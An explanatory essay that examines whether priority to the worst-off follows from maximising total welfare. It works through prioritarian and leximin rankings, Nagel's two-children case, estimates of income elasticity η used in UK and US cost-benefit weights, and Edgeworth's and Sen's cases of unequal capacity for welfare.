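# Can priority to the worst-off be derived from maximising total welfare?

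## What would it mean to derive priority from total welfare?

Utilitarianism is the view that one outcome is better than another when it contains more total welfare, which is the sum of everyone's welfare with each unit counted equally. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of (pleasure, satisfied desires, or a longer list of goods such as health and friendship), and a utilitarian can hold any of these accounts.

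Many people start instead from the idea that those who are worst off have first claim on help. In the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, UN member states promised to try "to reach the furthest behind first". The US Catholic bishops took a similar position in a 1986 letter. According to Spring Hill College's summary, the letter held that the poor have the "single most urgent economic claim on the conscience of the ...".

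Utilitarians often argue that the two principles do not conflict, because anyone who maximises total welfare will help the worst-off first. A hungry person gains more from a meal than a well-fed one does, so the meal should go to the hungry person, and no special principle is needed to justify this. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit grants that utilitarians can say this, since people who are badly off are likely to be easier to help. Venkatesh (2025) goes further in *Utilitarianism Is a Form of Egalitarianism* and argues that utilitarians are egalitarians.

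If the reply is right, priority to the worst-off needs no separate justification. That depends on what priority is and what it takes to derive one principle from another, which people on both sides tend to leave vague. The same question arises for developers of AI systems that learn from many people's preferences, because they have to combine those preferences into a single objective.

### Four ways to compare two outcomes

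We can write an outcome as a list of welfare levels, with one number per person. In (10, 2), one person is at level 10 and another is at level 2. The worst-off person is the one with the lowest number, regardless of how much that person could gain.

The numbers must let us compare levels of welfare (whether one person is better off than another) and differences (whether one change would do more for her than another would for him), both within a life and between lives. Parfit insists that each unit is a roughly equal benefit wherever it falls on the scale, so someone who rises from 99 to 100 gains about as much as someone who rises from 9 to 10. The units therefore cannot be dollars or meals, since a dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Parfit doubts that such precise numbers exist even in principle and uses them only to show the structure of a case. But without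 roughly equal units, we could not ask whether a benefit of a given size matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

The utilitarian score of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N, where w₁ is the first person's welfare and N is the number of people. The outcome (12, 1) scores 13 and (10, 2) scores 12, so (12, 1) is better by this measure, even though the worse-off person has half as much welfare as in (10, 2).

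Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit of a given size matters more the lower the recipient's level of welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the standard formula. Like a utilitarian, a prioritarian adds across people, but first puts each person's welfare through a function g, so that the score is g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N). The function must be strictly increasing, so that more welfare always makes an outcome better, and strictly concave, so that its curve flattens as welfare rises. If g is the square root, for example, three units that lift someone from 2 to 5 add 0.82 to the score, while three units that lift someone from 7 to 10 add only 0.52. With this g, (10, 2) scores 4.58 and (12, 1) scores 4.46, the reverse of the utilitarian ranking. The weight given to a benefit depends only on the recipient's own level of welfare,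 not on how it compares with anyone else's. Different choices of g give different versions of prioritarianism, some of which barely depart from the sum of welfare while others depart from it a lot.

Leximin is far more severe, because no gain to a better-off person, however large, can make up for a loss to the worst-off. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, defines it as a sequence of comparisons. The outcome whose worst-off person is better off ranks higher. If the worst-off tie, the comparison moves to the second worst-off, and so on upwards. Leximin therefore ranks (3, 3) above (10, 2), although the total falls from 12 to 6. It ranks (3, 9) above (3, 7) because the worst-off tie at 3 and the other person has 9 rather than 7. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of welfare would rank (10, 2) above (3, 3).

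The remaining tool is a test called the Pigou–Dalton principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. It holds that an outcome improves when a fixed amount of welfare moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, provided this shrinks the gap between them and affects nobody else. Moving three units from the first person in (10, 2) to the second gives (7, 5). Leximin ranks this higher because the worse-off person now has 5 instead of 2. The square-root prioritarian also ranks it higher, since the score rises from 4.58 to 4.88. For a utilitarian, the two outcomes are equally good because the total is still 12. The Stanford entry treats this principle as the exact point on which prioritarians and utilitarians disagree.

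### Nagel's two children

The best-known case for telling these rules apart comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *The Justification of Equality* (1977). A parent who is about to change jobs has two children, one healthy and quite happy, the other with a painful handicap. The family could move to an expensive city, where the second child would get special medical treatment and schooling, but the family would live less well, in an unpleasant and dangerous neighbourhood. Or it could move to a semi-rural suburb, where the first child, who loves sports and nature, would thrive.

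Nagel then stipulates that the first child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the second would from the city. Treatment would make the second child less miserable but not happy, and he too would suffer from the poorer home. The family has nothing to spare, so the parent cannot compensate either child afterwards. Nagel nonetheless thinks that helping the second child is more urgent, though he adds that the urgency might not be decisive.

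Parfit put numbers on the choice. In the city the first child is at 20 and the second at 10; in the suburb they are at 25 and 9. The rules then come out like this:

| Rule | City (20, 10) | Suburb (25, 9) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 30 | 34 | Suburb |
| Prioritarian, g(w) = √w | 7.63 | 8.00 | Suburb |
| Prioritarian, g(w) = −1/w | −0.150 | −0.151 | City |
| Leximin (lowest level) | 10 | 9 | City |

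The total is higher in the suburb, even though the second child is worse off there than he would be in the city and far worse off than his sibling. That is the standard lesson of the case, but the middle rows show a less familiar one. The first child gains five units from the suburb and the second loses one, so a prioritarian who favours the city must count the second child's unit more than five times as heavily as the average unit the first child gains. The square root gives that unit far too little weight, and the steeper function −1/w gives it barely enough. A utilitarian must therefore choose the suburb, while a prioritarian could favour either, depending on how much priority they give to the worse off.

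Nagel also adds a third child, as healthy and happy as the first, and holds that the urgency of helping the second stays essentially the same. Suppose the third child has the same figures as the first. The suburb's lead in total welfare grows from 4 to 9, and even the −1/w prioritarian now moves to the suburb. Only leximin still favours the city. Nagel was comparing people in pairs and leaving numbers out, which is a different way of favouring the worse off from giving their benefits extra weight and then adding. (He was not fully at ease with it himself. Later in the same lecture he finds it hard to believe that numbers never count.)

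A useful derivation of priority from total welfare must start from a measure of welfare that someone could accept without first knowing which outcome is right. Otherwise, the dispute can be removed by changing the scale. If we redefine welfare as the prioritarian's −1/w and add it up, the sum now favours the city in the two-child case, and the utilitarian and the prioritarian agree about everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a version of this argument and gives the prioritarian reply that a welfare measure should be plausible on its own and not "rigged" to fit a moral ranking. The new scale contradicts Nagel's stipulation that the first child gains more from the suburb than the second does from the city. Sen made much the same complaint in 1979, arguing that hardly anyone will object to adding numbers scaled to match moral importance, but only because doing so commits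 them to so little.

### What exactly is the claim?

"Help the worst-off first" can mean at least three things, and utilitarians have good support for only some of them.

Priority to the worst-off can mean that the poor should get more of the available resources, such as money, medicine or housing (the resource claim). The utilitarian case for this claim rests on diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further unit of a resource tends to add less welfare than the one before. Nagel, who is not a utilitarian, accepts this as a sound argument for economic equality, but describes it as non-egalitarian because it does not assume that equality is good in itself.

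Priority to the worst-off can also be a claim about welfare itself, that a benefit of a given size counts for more when it goes to someone whose welfare is low. This weight claim is prioritarianism, and diminishing marginal utility does not support it. As MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023) explain in *The Equality Objection*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, goods have diminishing marginal utility but welfare does not, since a unit of welfare is by definition worth the same to whoever receives it. A prioritarian can accept this and still hold that it matters more, morally, for the unit to go to someone worse off.

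The first-claim principle is that the neediest should be served first. The neediest here are those who lack most of what a decent life requires, rather than those with the lowest overall welfare. This principle is closest to what the bishops had in mind.

The poor, the worst-off and the neediest are often but not always the same people, so claims about them are easily confused. Venkatesh describes a rich and powerful man whose migraines have wrecked his work and relationships. His life goes worse than that of the woman who cleans his office, who has a thousandth of his wealth but good health and a happy family. She has priority under the resource claim, while he has priority under the weight claim. Parfit similarly separates need from level of welfare. A disabled person may need a wheelchair more urgently than an able-bodied person needs anything, and still have the better life overall. Parfit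 also imagines a choice between slightly relieving a painful illness that occasionally strikes the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the poor, where the holidays would do more good. Someone who thinks that relief of pain comes first even here would be giving the smaller benefit to the better-off. Parfit does not find that view absurd, but it is neither utilitarian nor prioritarian.

There is some evidence that people apply their intuitions about resources to welfare without noticing. Greene and Baron (2001), in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, asked people to judge how desirable various distributions of money or life expectancy were. Participants gave less weight to changes at the high end. They also rated how good each outcome was for an individual, and then judged distributions described by those ratings instead of dollars or years. They again gave less weight to changes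 at the high end, to about the same degree, although the ratings already reflected the diminishing benefit of extra money or years.

Greene and Baron explain this result as an intuition about goods that people wrongly extend to utility. Utilitarians can use that explanation to cast doubt on the weight claim, which may appeal to us only because we keep picturing money. But a convinced prioritarian who understood the question perfectly would have given the same answers. And if people do confuse goods with utility, utilitarians can make the same mistake. They make it when they argue that money does more for the poor and conclude that the welfare of the worst-off has priority.

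### What would count as deriving it?

The weakest thing a utilitarian might mean by "my principle already says so" is that the two principles agree in most actual cases. Agreement is easy to have and easy to lose. Go back to the two children and suppose the city's doctors are better than Parfit's figures imply, so that the second child would reach 15 there instead of 10. The city now totals 35 against the suburb's 34, and the utilitarian packs for the city along with Nagel. Make the doctors slightly worse, so that he would reach only 13, and the utilitarian turns round. How the boy would fare in the suburb has not changed at any point. Parfit describes the difference in just these terms: utilitarians put badly off people first when, and because, they can help them more, while on the view he is exploring their claim holds even when others could help them less. (His reasons for that view are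 a separate matter.)

At the other extreme, deriving priority would mean deducing it from the total-welfare principle alone. The weight claim cannot be derived this way, because it contradicts utilitarianism. The outcomes (10, 2) and (7, 5) have the same total, so a utilitarian must call them equally good, while a prioritarian must call the second one better. Venkatesh concedes that when the sum of welfare is fixed, utilitarians do not care who has it.

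An intermediate kind of derivation combines the total-welfare principle with facts about the world, and this is what serious defenders of the reply have in mind. Sen gives the textbook example. Suppose a cake of fixed size is to be divided among people who turn cake into welfare in the same way, with each further slice adding less than the last. Total welfare is highest when everyone would gain the same from a little more cake, because otherwise moving some to a person who would gain more would raise the total. Since the people are alike, this happens only when their shares are equal, which makes their levels of welfare equal too. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity". The equal levels are a by-product of maximising the total, and they depend on everyone being alike, which people are not.

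Parfit calls the utilitarian argument "coincidental" because it merely happens to be true that resources do less for people who are better off. Venkatesh replies that it is no accident that food does more for a starving person than champagne does for a rich one, and that tendencies like this are deep, general and permanent. That is a fair answer for money and food, and it may be all the answer needed there, since Venkatesh holds that the distribution of wealth is what real egalitarian movements care about. But even if these tendencies held without exception, they would only show who should get the resources. Each unit of welfare would still count the same whoever received it, so the resource claim could be true while the weight claim was still false for a utilitarian.

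## When does maximising total welfare send resources to the poorest?

The resource claim is the utilitarian's strongest case. It follows strictly from the three assumptions behind Sen's cake: the stock to be shared is fixed, everyone turns it into welfare in the same way, and marginal utility diminishes. A utilitarian who accepts all three must keep moving money from richer people to poorer ones until everyone has the same amount.

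### Why equal shares maximise the total

Let u(x) be the welfare a person gets from an income of x. Suppose he has x and she has a smaller income, y, and we move an amount t from him to her, where t is smaller than the gap between them. Count the transfer pound by pound. The first pound she receives sits on top of an income of y. He keeps x − t, and the first of the pounds he lost sat on top of that. Since t is smaller than the gap, x − t is still more than y, so that pound did less for him than the matching pound does for her. The same goes for the second pound and every later one. She gains more than he loses, and the total rises. (If t were the whole gap, they would merely swap places and the total would stay the same.)

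To show that equal shares beat every other division, let m be the average income and draw the straight line that touches the curve of u at m. Because the curve flattens as income rises, it lies below this line everywhere except at m:

u(x) ≤ u(m) + s(x − m)

Here s is the slope of the curve at m. When we add this up over all N people, the last term vanishes, because the amounts by which some are above the average cancel the amounts by which others are below it. Total welfare is therefore at most N × u(m), which is what equal shares give, and any unequal division gives less.

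The same reasoning applies to someone with new money to give away. The next pound does the most good where income is lowest, so it goes to the poorest person until her income matches the second poorest person's, then to both of them equally until they match the third, and so on. A defender of leximin would give out the money in the same order. This holds however quickly the curve flattens, as long as it does flatten.

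### From Bentham to Pigou

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, made most of this argument. His *Principles of the Civil Code* has one chapter on the propositions "on which the advantage of Equality is founded" and a later one on the conflict between equality and security. He compares a prince with a thousand labourers whose combined wealth equals his. He argues that the prince is probably happier than the average labourer, but not a thousand times happier, and that even five times would be a lot.

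Bentham states this as a set of axioms in the notes that became *Pannomial Fragments*, some of them dated June 1831. He writes that when a person receives successive particles of wealth, "the second will produce less [happiness] than the first, the third than the second". He doubts that ten thousand times the wealth brings even twice the happiness. Assuming it does bring twice, he calculates that a legislator with 10,000 particles to distribute does 5,000 times as much good by giving one each to 10,000 people as by giving them all to one person.

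In *Pannomial Fragments*, Bentham claims that moving £1 a year from someone with £100,000 to someone with £10 increases happiness, while moving it to someone with £99,999 reduces it. The second claim does not follow from diminishing returns, since the two people would only swap places. It also needs a premise from his work on the civil code, that a loss disappoints an expectation and people feel losses more keenly than equal gains. Still, he concludes that if we looked only at first-order effects, we should take from the richest "till the fortunes of all were reduced to an equality", or nearly so. He then rejects this levelling because of its effects on security and work.

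Scholars disagree about whether Bentham valued distribution only as a means to the greatest total, a dispute that *A Note about Bentham on Equality and about the Greatest Happiness Principle* (1973) takes up. In *Happiness, Well-Being, and William Thompson's Social(ist) Utilitarianism*, Kaswan (2008) describes how Thompson, whom Bentham once called a disciple, was more radical than Bentham and built a socialist theory on his premises.

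Economists inherited the version that Pigou gave a century later in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. He writes that a transfer from a relatively rich man to a relatively poor man "of similar temperament" satisfies more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones, and so "must increase the aggregate sum of satisfaction". He also points out that part of rich people's satisfaction comes from being richer than others, and that they keep this part if they all lose income together. But he says that a larger share for the poor raises welfare on the condition that it "does not lead to a contraction in the size of the national ...", or national income.

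Pigou also limited the argument to transfers from richer to poorer people. It does not cover every change that makes incomes less unequal by some statistical measure. Suppose three people's incomes change from 5, 5 and 20 to 2, 14 and 14. The average stays at 10 and the standard deviation falls. But if welfare rises with the logarithm of income, total welfare falls too, because one of the two poorest people has lost more than half of her income.

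### How fast does the value of money fall?

To favour the poorest when dividing a fixed amount of money, a utilitarian only needs to know that an extra dollar adds less to a richer person's welfare. If helping the poor costs others more money than the poor receive, the utilitarian also needs to know how much less that dollar adds.

Economists usually describe how fast extra income loses welfare value with a single number, the elasticity η. When income rises by 1 per cent, the welfare value of a further pound falls by about η per cent. The standard formula for welfare is u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η), where c is income. When η is 1, the formula is u(c) = log(c) instead. In both cases, the welfare value of one more pound is proportional to 1/c^η.

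In the logarithmic case, an extra 1,000 raises welfare by 0.095 for someone with an income of 10,000 and by 0.010 for someone with 100,000. For a single extra pound, the ratio is 10 to 1, and it rises steeply with η. The table also gives the largest share of a small transfer from a richer person to someone with half their income that could be lost without reducing total welfare. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, calculate these losses to help readers judge which η they find believable.

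| η | Value of a pound to someone with half the income | Largest acceptable loss in that transfer | Value of a pound to someone with a tenth of the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 50% | 10 times |
| 1.25 | 2.4 times | 58% | 18 times |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 65% | 32 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 75% | 100 times |

For any two outcomes with finitely many people, a large enough η makes the sum of welfare rank them as leximin does. When η is above 1, maximising the sum is the same as minimising the sum of 1/c^(η−1) over everyone. The largest of these terms belongs to the person with the lowest income, who is also the worst-off, since everyone here gets the same welfare from the same income. As η grows, that term eventually outweighs all the others combined. If the poorest person has the same income in both outcomes, those terms cancel and the comparison depends on the next poorest person.

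The η needed for maximising total welfare to agree with leximin can be very large. Suppose the poorest person, on 10,000, would lose 100 so that someone on 20,000 could have 40,000. Leximin forbids this. With an η of 1.5, the welfare gain is about 41 times the loss, and maximising total welfare rules out the change only if η is above about 5.4. If the same loss would let a million people on 20,000 double their incomes, η would have to be about 23. No finite η is high enough for every case.

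### Measuring η

Freeman and Groom, whom the UK Treasury commissioned to review its discount rate, bring together the British evidence. Much of it comes from a study by Groom and Maddison that compared several ways of estimating η.

The most direct method uses surveys of life satisfaction. Layard and colleagues used the British Household Panel Survey to estimate how fast the gain in reported satisfaction from extra income shrinks as income rises. Their estimate of η was about 1.32, with a margin of error that includes 1. This comes close to measuring what the utilitarian argument needs, but only if a move from 3 to 4 on the scale represents the same gain in welfare as a move from 7 to 8, and the same gain for different people.

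Tax schedules give another estimate of η. If a government sets taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of welfare, η equals ln(1 − marginal rate) divided by ln(1 − average rate). If someone pays 20 per cent of her income in tax and 30 per cent on her last pound, η is 1.6. For η to be 10, she would have to pay 89 per cent on her last pound, which suggests how far ordinary tax systems are from leximin. Groom and Maddison estimated η at 1.515 from the contemporary UK schedule and about 1.57 from the schedules of 1949 to 2010.

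People's choices about risk give the highest estimate. If a pound matters much more when you are poor, you should pay to insure against becoming poor, and Groom and Maddison inferred an η of 2.19 from British spending on insurance. (Someone with an η of 10 would turn down a gamble with equal chances of doubling her income for life and cutting it by 8 per cent.) The estimate from how households shift consumption between years when interest rates change is about 1.6. Their pooled estimate across methods is 1.53, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61.

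The agreement is encouraging, but these methods do not all measure the same thing. Freeman and Groom distinguish two reasons why society might value a pound less when it goes to a richer person: the pound may add less to her welfare, or society may give her welfare less weight, as a prioritarian would. Voters and politicians need not distinguish these reasons when they design a tax system. A utilitarian who takes η from the tax schedule may therefore mistake priority for the worse off for a fact about how much money adds to welfare. Estimates of η can also be biased downwards. Those from foreign aid are sometimes below 1, but it would be odd to conclude from small aid budgets that money does little for the very poor.

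Hammitt (2026) concludes that every available method needs strong assumptions, so analysts have to choose their weights by judgement. Expert opinion also varies. In Freeman and Groom's survey for their review, the median answer was 1 across all respondents and 1.4 among the experts. Freeman and Groom settled on 1.25. Even the insurance figure, the highest of the British estimates, is less than half the value needed to protect the poorest person in the simplest example above.

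### The weights governments use

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up what people would pay for a policy's benefits, counting every pound equally. This favours the rich, who will pay more for the same improvement because they miss the money less. Acland and Greenberg, in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, call weights that correct this bias "utility-weights". A group's weight is its income divided by the national median, raised to the power −η. If η is 1.25, a pound for people on half the median income counts as 2.4 pounds.

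The UK Treasury gives this formula in *The Green Book*, its guidance on appraising public spending. The 2022 edition used an η of 1.3 for these weights. The February 2026 edition more strongly encourages officials to use weights where they are relevant, according to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*.

The Treasury also uses η to compare people living at different times. If incomes grow, people in the future will be richer, so a pound will do less for them than for us. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026) set η at 1.0 for this purpose, while citing estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. With expected growth of 2 per cent a year, that added 2 percentage points to the discount rate. Another 1.5 points for impatience and catastrophic risk brought the rate to 3.5 per cent.

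That calculation is now out of date. Freeman and Groom recommended in June that the Treasury use an η of 1.25 for both discounting and weights. HM Treasury revised its approach to discounting on 28 October, and the University of York (2026) reports that the headline rate has fallen to 3 per cent. The η behind the new rate can't be worked out from the rate alone, because the rate also depends on growth and risk.

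In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, issued a new version of its Circular A-4 on 9 November 2023. This version let agencies weight costs and benefits by the same formula with an η of 1.4, so that a dollar counted as $2.60 for people on half the median income and $0.38 for people on twice the median. It applied to newly proposed rules from 1 March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. An executive order revoked it in January 2025 and restored the 2003 version, which has no such weights. OMB carried out the order in February.

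Some economists had opposed the change from the start. Kenkel told OMB that its draft no longer described standard benefit-cost analysis. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* objects that the weights assume identical welfare functions for everyone and could cause large inefficiencies when agencies apply them to property losses. With an η of 1.4, for example, preventing $100 of flood damage to households on half the median income counts for more than preventing $600 to households on twice the median. A utilitarian who accepts that value of η should accept this result, unless there is a cheaper way to help the poorer households, such as protecting the more valuable property and giving the poorer households some of the savings. If they are not compensated, the objection amounts to counting dollars instead of welfare.

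HM Treasury leaves out the income effect when it discounts health benefits, on the grounds that an extra year of life does not lose value as people get richer. The argument for using these weights to direct money to the poor therefore does not apply to extra years of life.

### When sharing shrinks the stock

Bentham thought the assumption most likely to fail was that the stock of wealth is fixed. He argued that if people knew the state would level all fortunes, they would fear for their property, and the certainty of not enjoying the fruits of their work would bring "the extinction of all inducement to labour". Complete levelling would indeed remove almost all the financial reward for extra work. In a community of 1,000 people who share everything equally, someone who earns an extra £1,000 keeps £1.

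A utilitarian can count the losses from partial redistribution along with its benefits. Suppose two people have incomes of £80,000 and £20,000, and only 50p of each pound taken from the richer person reaches the poorer, with the rest lost to administration and reduced work. With an η of 1, transfers increase total welfare until the richer person has exactly twice as much as the poorer, which happens at £60,000 and £30,000. Past that point, each pound taken reduces the richer person's welfare by more than the remaining 50p increases the poorer person's.

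Leximin would continue to 40,000 each. With logarithmic welfare, that outcome has the same total as the starting point, so a utilitarian would see no improvement. The two views agree about handing out new money, but they disagree here, because the utilitarian stops when the poorest person could still gain 10,000 and leaves the money with someone twice as rich. A higher η brings the outcome with the highest total closer to equality (about 53,000 and 33,500 when η is 1.5) but never makes it fully equal.

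The seriousness of this problem depends on how much is lost, which varies with the tax and the people paying it. If the loss is 10 per cent, the utilitarian stops redistributing when incomes are only 11 per cent apart. Bentham's warning about the end of all work is a good reason not to equalise incomes completely, but it gives little reason to leave them as they are.

### Giving across a hundredfold gap

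Losses of this kind matter much less when the income gap is very wide. If a donor lives on £50,000 a year and a recipient on £500, an extra pound is worth 100 times as much to the recipient when η is 1, and 1,000 times as much when η is 1.5. With η at 1, a small gift would raise total welfare even if 98 per cent of it were lost on the way.

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) makes the best-known case for giving to the very poor. Singer argues that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. In its strong form, this principle means giving until another gift would hurt us as much as it helped the recipient. People who are not utilitarians can accept the principle, but diminishing marginal utility makes it very demanding, because a well-off person can give away a great deal before the sacrifice becomes comparable.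 Singer also recognised that giving too much can reduce the amount available to give. A country that gave away 40 per cent of its income might slow its economy so much that it ended up giving less than if it had stopped at 25 per cent.

GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, applies the same idea in its estimates by valuing each doubling of a person's consumption equally, which amounts to an η of 1. Yet much of the money it directs pays for health programmes such as malaria prevention, because it estimates that they do more good per dollar than giving cash to poor households. The people these programmes reach are mostly very poor by world standards, but GiveWell selects the programmes by how much good each dollar does, so someone even poorer whom a dollar would help less gets lower priority.

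## What if the neediest gain less from each unit of resources?

The case for giving to the poorest has so far depended on people with the same income getting the same welfare from it and gaining the same from a little more. Illness, disability and temperament all make this false. A woman with chronic pain may enjoy a holiday less than her healthy neighbour would, which is a utilitarian reason to give her less. But she may also have to spend half her income on treatment her neighbour doesn't need, which is a reason to give her more.

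### Edgeworth on capacity for happiness

In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), the economist Francis Edgeworth asked how to distribute wealth and work to produce the greatest possible happiness. Like Bentham, he accepted diminishing marginal utility, but he did not assume that people are alike. He defined one person as having a greater capacity for happiness than another if she gets both more pleasure from any given amount of wealth and more extra pleasure from any given addition to it.

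Edgeworth then hands out wealth in small increments. Everyone starts with just enough to bring them to the zero point of happiness. The next increment goes to someone of the highest capacity, and the one after that to another person of the same capacity, because the first person would now gain slightly less from it. This continues until everyone in that group has so much that an increment would do more good for someone in the group with the next-highest capacity. Shares end up equal among people of the same capacity and larger for those with more.

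Edgeworth's definition combines a claim about how happy someone is at a given income with a claim about how much happiness they gain from more income, and he saw that one can be true without the other. Someone might be happier than other people at any income and yet gain less from an addition to it. He says that the size of the gain mainly governs the distribution of wealth, so such a person would get a smaller share. Unhappy people lose out if more wealth would do little for them, not simply because they are unhappy.

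Edgeworth believed that capacity for pleasure rises with evolution and that we can already judge it roughly. He used "supposed differences of capacity" to justify the privileges of birth, talent and the male sex on utilitarian grounds, and he suggested extra votes for people with more capacity for happiness. Bentham's follower William Thompson had objected that such differences come from education. Edgeworth replied that this objection could hardly stand given what people now knew about heredity. Few readers today would accept his ranking, but his method of distribution does not depend on it and works equally well with one that puts severely disabled people last.

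He made an exception for famine, arguing that if having nothing means infinite pain, shares approach equality as the stock shrinks, even between people of unequal capacity. This is weaker than it sounds, because the ratio between the shares may not change. Suppose welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, and an extra unit always adds twice as much to one person's welfare as to that of another person with the same wealth. The first person then gets two-thirds of the stock however small it is, and the gap between their shares closes only because both shares approach zero.

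### Sen's disabled person

Sen uses the same reasoning as an objection to utilitarianism. In his example, a disabled person gets half as much utility from any given income as another person, whom he calls a pleasure-wizard. Suppose we have 100 units of income to divide between them. From x units, the pleasure-wizard, A, gets a welfare of √x, and the disabled person, B, gets ½√x.

The total is highest when both would gain the same from one more unit, which happens when A has 80 units and B has 20. A's welfare is then 8.9 and B's is 2.2. With equal shares, A's would be 7.1 and B's would be 3.5. Sen observes that B is worse off both because he gets less from any income and because he has less income.

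Sen's objection concerns people who have a lower level of welfare and would also gain less from extra income at the point of equal division. He does not say that disabled people in general gain less, and he grants that where they gain more, a utilitarian would give them more. He also does not insist that B's disadvantage must outweigh A's larger gains. Giving the disadvantage some weight of its own already departs from utilitarianism.

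Sen turned this case into the Weak Equity Axiom in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). Suppose B is worse off than A whenever they have the same income. The axiom requires the best division of a fixed amount of income to give B more than A. *Rawls versus Bentham* (Sen 1974) gives a milder version, which requires only that B not get less. Maximising the sum of welfare violates even this version. If B's welfare at any given income is a fixed fraction of A's, then at equal incomes B's gain from another unit is the same fraction of A's gain, so moving income from B to A raises the total.

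A prioritarian can also violate the axiom. The table shows how supporters of different rules would divide the 100 units. It uses the same functions as for Nagel's two children, plus the logarithm.

| Rule | Units for B | A's welfare | B's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 20 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Prioritarian, g(w) = √w | 39 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| Prioritarian, g(w) = log w | 50 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Prioritarian, g(w) = −1/w | 61 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
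| Leximin | 80 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The square-root prioritarian gives B nearly twice as much as the utilitarian does, but still less than half the total. The axiom therefore requires more than concern for the worse off does. It would apply even if B got only a hundredth of A's welfare from any income, and A's welfare would then have to fall from 10 to 7.1 so that B's could rise from 0 to 0.07. Sen later accepted the philosopher James Griffin's criticism that the 1973 version of the axiom is stronger than an objection to utilitarianism needs. The example of the disabled person is the stronger part of Sen's case.

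### How the disadvantage works

In Sen's example, B's disability halves the welfare B gets from each unit of resources. Disabilities can also lower welfare in other ways, and the division that maximises total welfare depends on how they lower it.

Suppose B's condition costs him a fixed 5 units of welfare, whatever his income. For example, he might have an untreatable pain that doesn't reduce his enjoyment of anything else. His welfare at income x is now √x − 5. Another unit of income does as much for him as for A at the same income, so total welfare is highest when each has 50. A's welfare is then 7.1 and B's is 2.1. A utilitarian would give B no extra income to compensate for his pain, while a defender of leximin would give him a total of about 83 units.

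Now suppose that B needs 20 units for medicine before he can get any welfare from the rest, but is otherwise just like A. The total is highest when B gets 60 units and A gets 40. Each then has 40 units to live on and a welfare of 6.3. Leximin recommends the same division. Utilitarians most like to discuss this kind of disability, since money spent on meeting the need does a great deal of good.

But B's share rises with his need only up to a point. If the medicine costs 49 units, the utilitarian gives B about 75. If it costs 51, the utilitarian gives everything to A, because meeting B's need and sharing what is left would bring total welfare to 9.9, while A can reach 10 alone. This assumes that B has zero welfare without the medicine. If going without it also caused him suffering worth 5 units of welfare, the utilitarian would pay for the medicine up to a cost of 87.5. A small rise in the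 cost of a very expensive need can therefore take a person from having the largest share to having none.

Many disabilities make everything more expensive, rather than imposing a single cost of this kind. A person who cannot use buses, for example, pays more for each journey. Suppose x units of resources give a person kx units of consumption, where k is smaller for someone who is disadvantaged. Suppose also that everyone gets the same welfare from the same consumption, and let η again measure how fast the value of extra consumption falls.

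One more unit of resources buys k units of consumption, each with a value proportional to 1/(kx)^η, so the gain from the extra unit is proportional to k^(1−η)/x^η. A utilitarian equalises this gain across people, which makes each person's share proportional to k^((1−η)/η).

A low k affects the gain from each unit of resources in two ways. The unit buys less, which favours giving the person fewer units. But the person also consumes less, so whatever the unit buys matters more. When η is 1, these effects cancel. The table shows how a utilitarian divides 100 units between A, whose k is 1, and B, whose k is one half.

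| η | Units for B | A's consumption | B's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 67 | 17 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 56 | 44 | 28 |
| 2 | 59 | 41 | 29 |
| 5 | 64 | 36 | 32 |

B gets more resources than A only if η is above 1, as most of the British estimates are. But B consumes less than A at every finite η, because consumption is proportional to k^(1/η). B would need two-thirds of the resources to consume as much as A. Matsuyama's *Equality of Capabilities and the Weak Equity Axiom* reaches that division in a similar example by equalising what people are able to do and be. A utilitarian would give B less than two-thirds, because the last units would add more to A's welfare.

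A high η helps someone less if their disability dulls enjoyment, as severe depression can. If each addition to B's consumption brings him half the welfare it would bring A at the same level, B's share rises only from 20% when η is 0.5 to 41% when η is 2, and it never reaches half. Before a utilitarian can say whether a disabled person should get more or less than others, they need to know whether the disability increases the resources needed to reach a given level of welfare or weakens enjoyment, though it may well do both.

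### Monsters, happy and unhappy

The division that maximises total welfare can be unequal to any degree if people differ enough. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined utility monsters, who gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Maximising total welfare seems to require that we all "be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we cannot imagine such a creature. The monster's life would have to be millions of times better than any life we know for total welfare to be highest with billions of people close to starvation. Similarly, on the square-root curve, a monster living among eight billion ordinary people would receive 99 per cent of the world's resources only if it got about 890,000 times as much welfare as any of them from the same income.

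Nozick's point does not depend on such an extreme case, though. If half of humanity got twice as much welfare from any income as the other half, a utilitarian would give the first half 80 per cent of everything. The monster does not have to be happy either. It could be the most miserable creature alive, because subtracting a large fixed amount from its welfare changes neither its gain from each unit nor the best division of resources.

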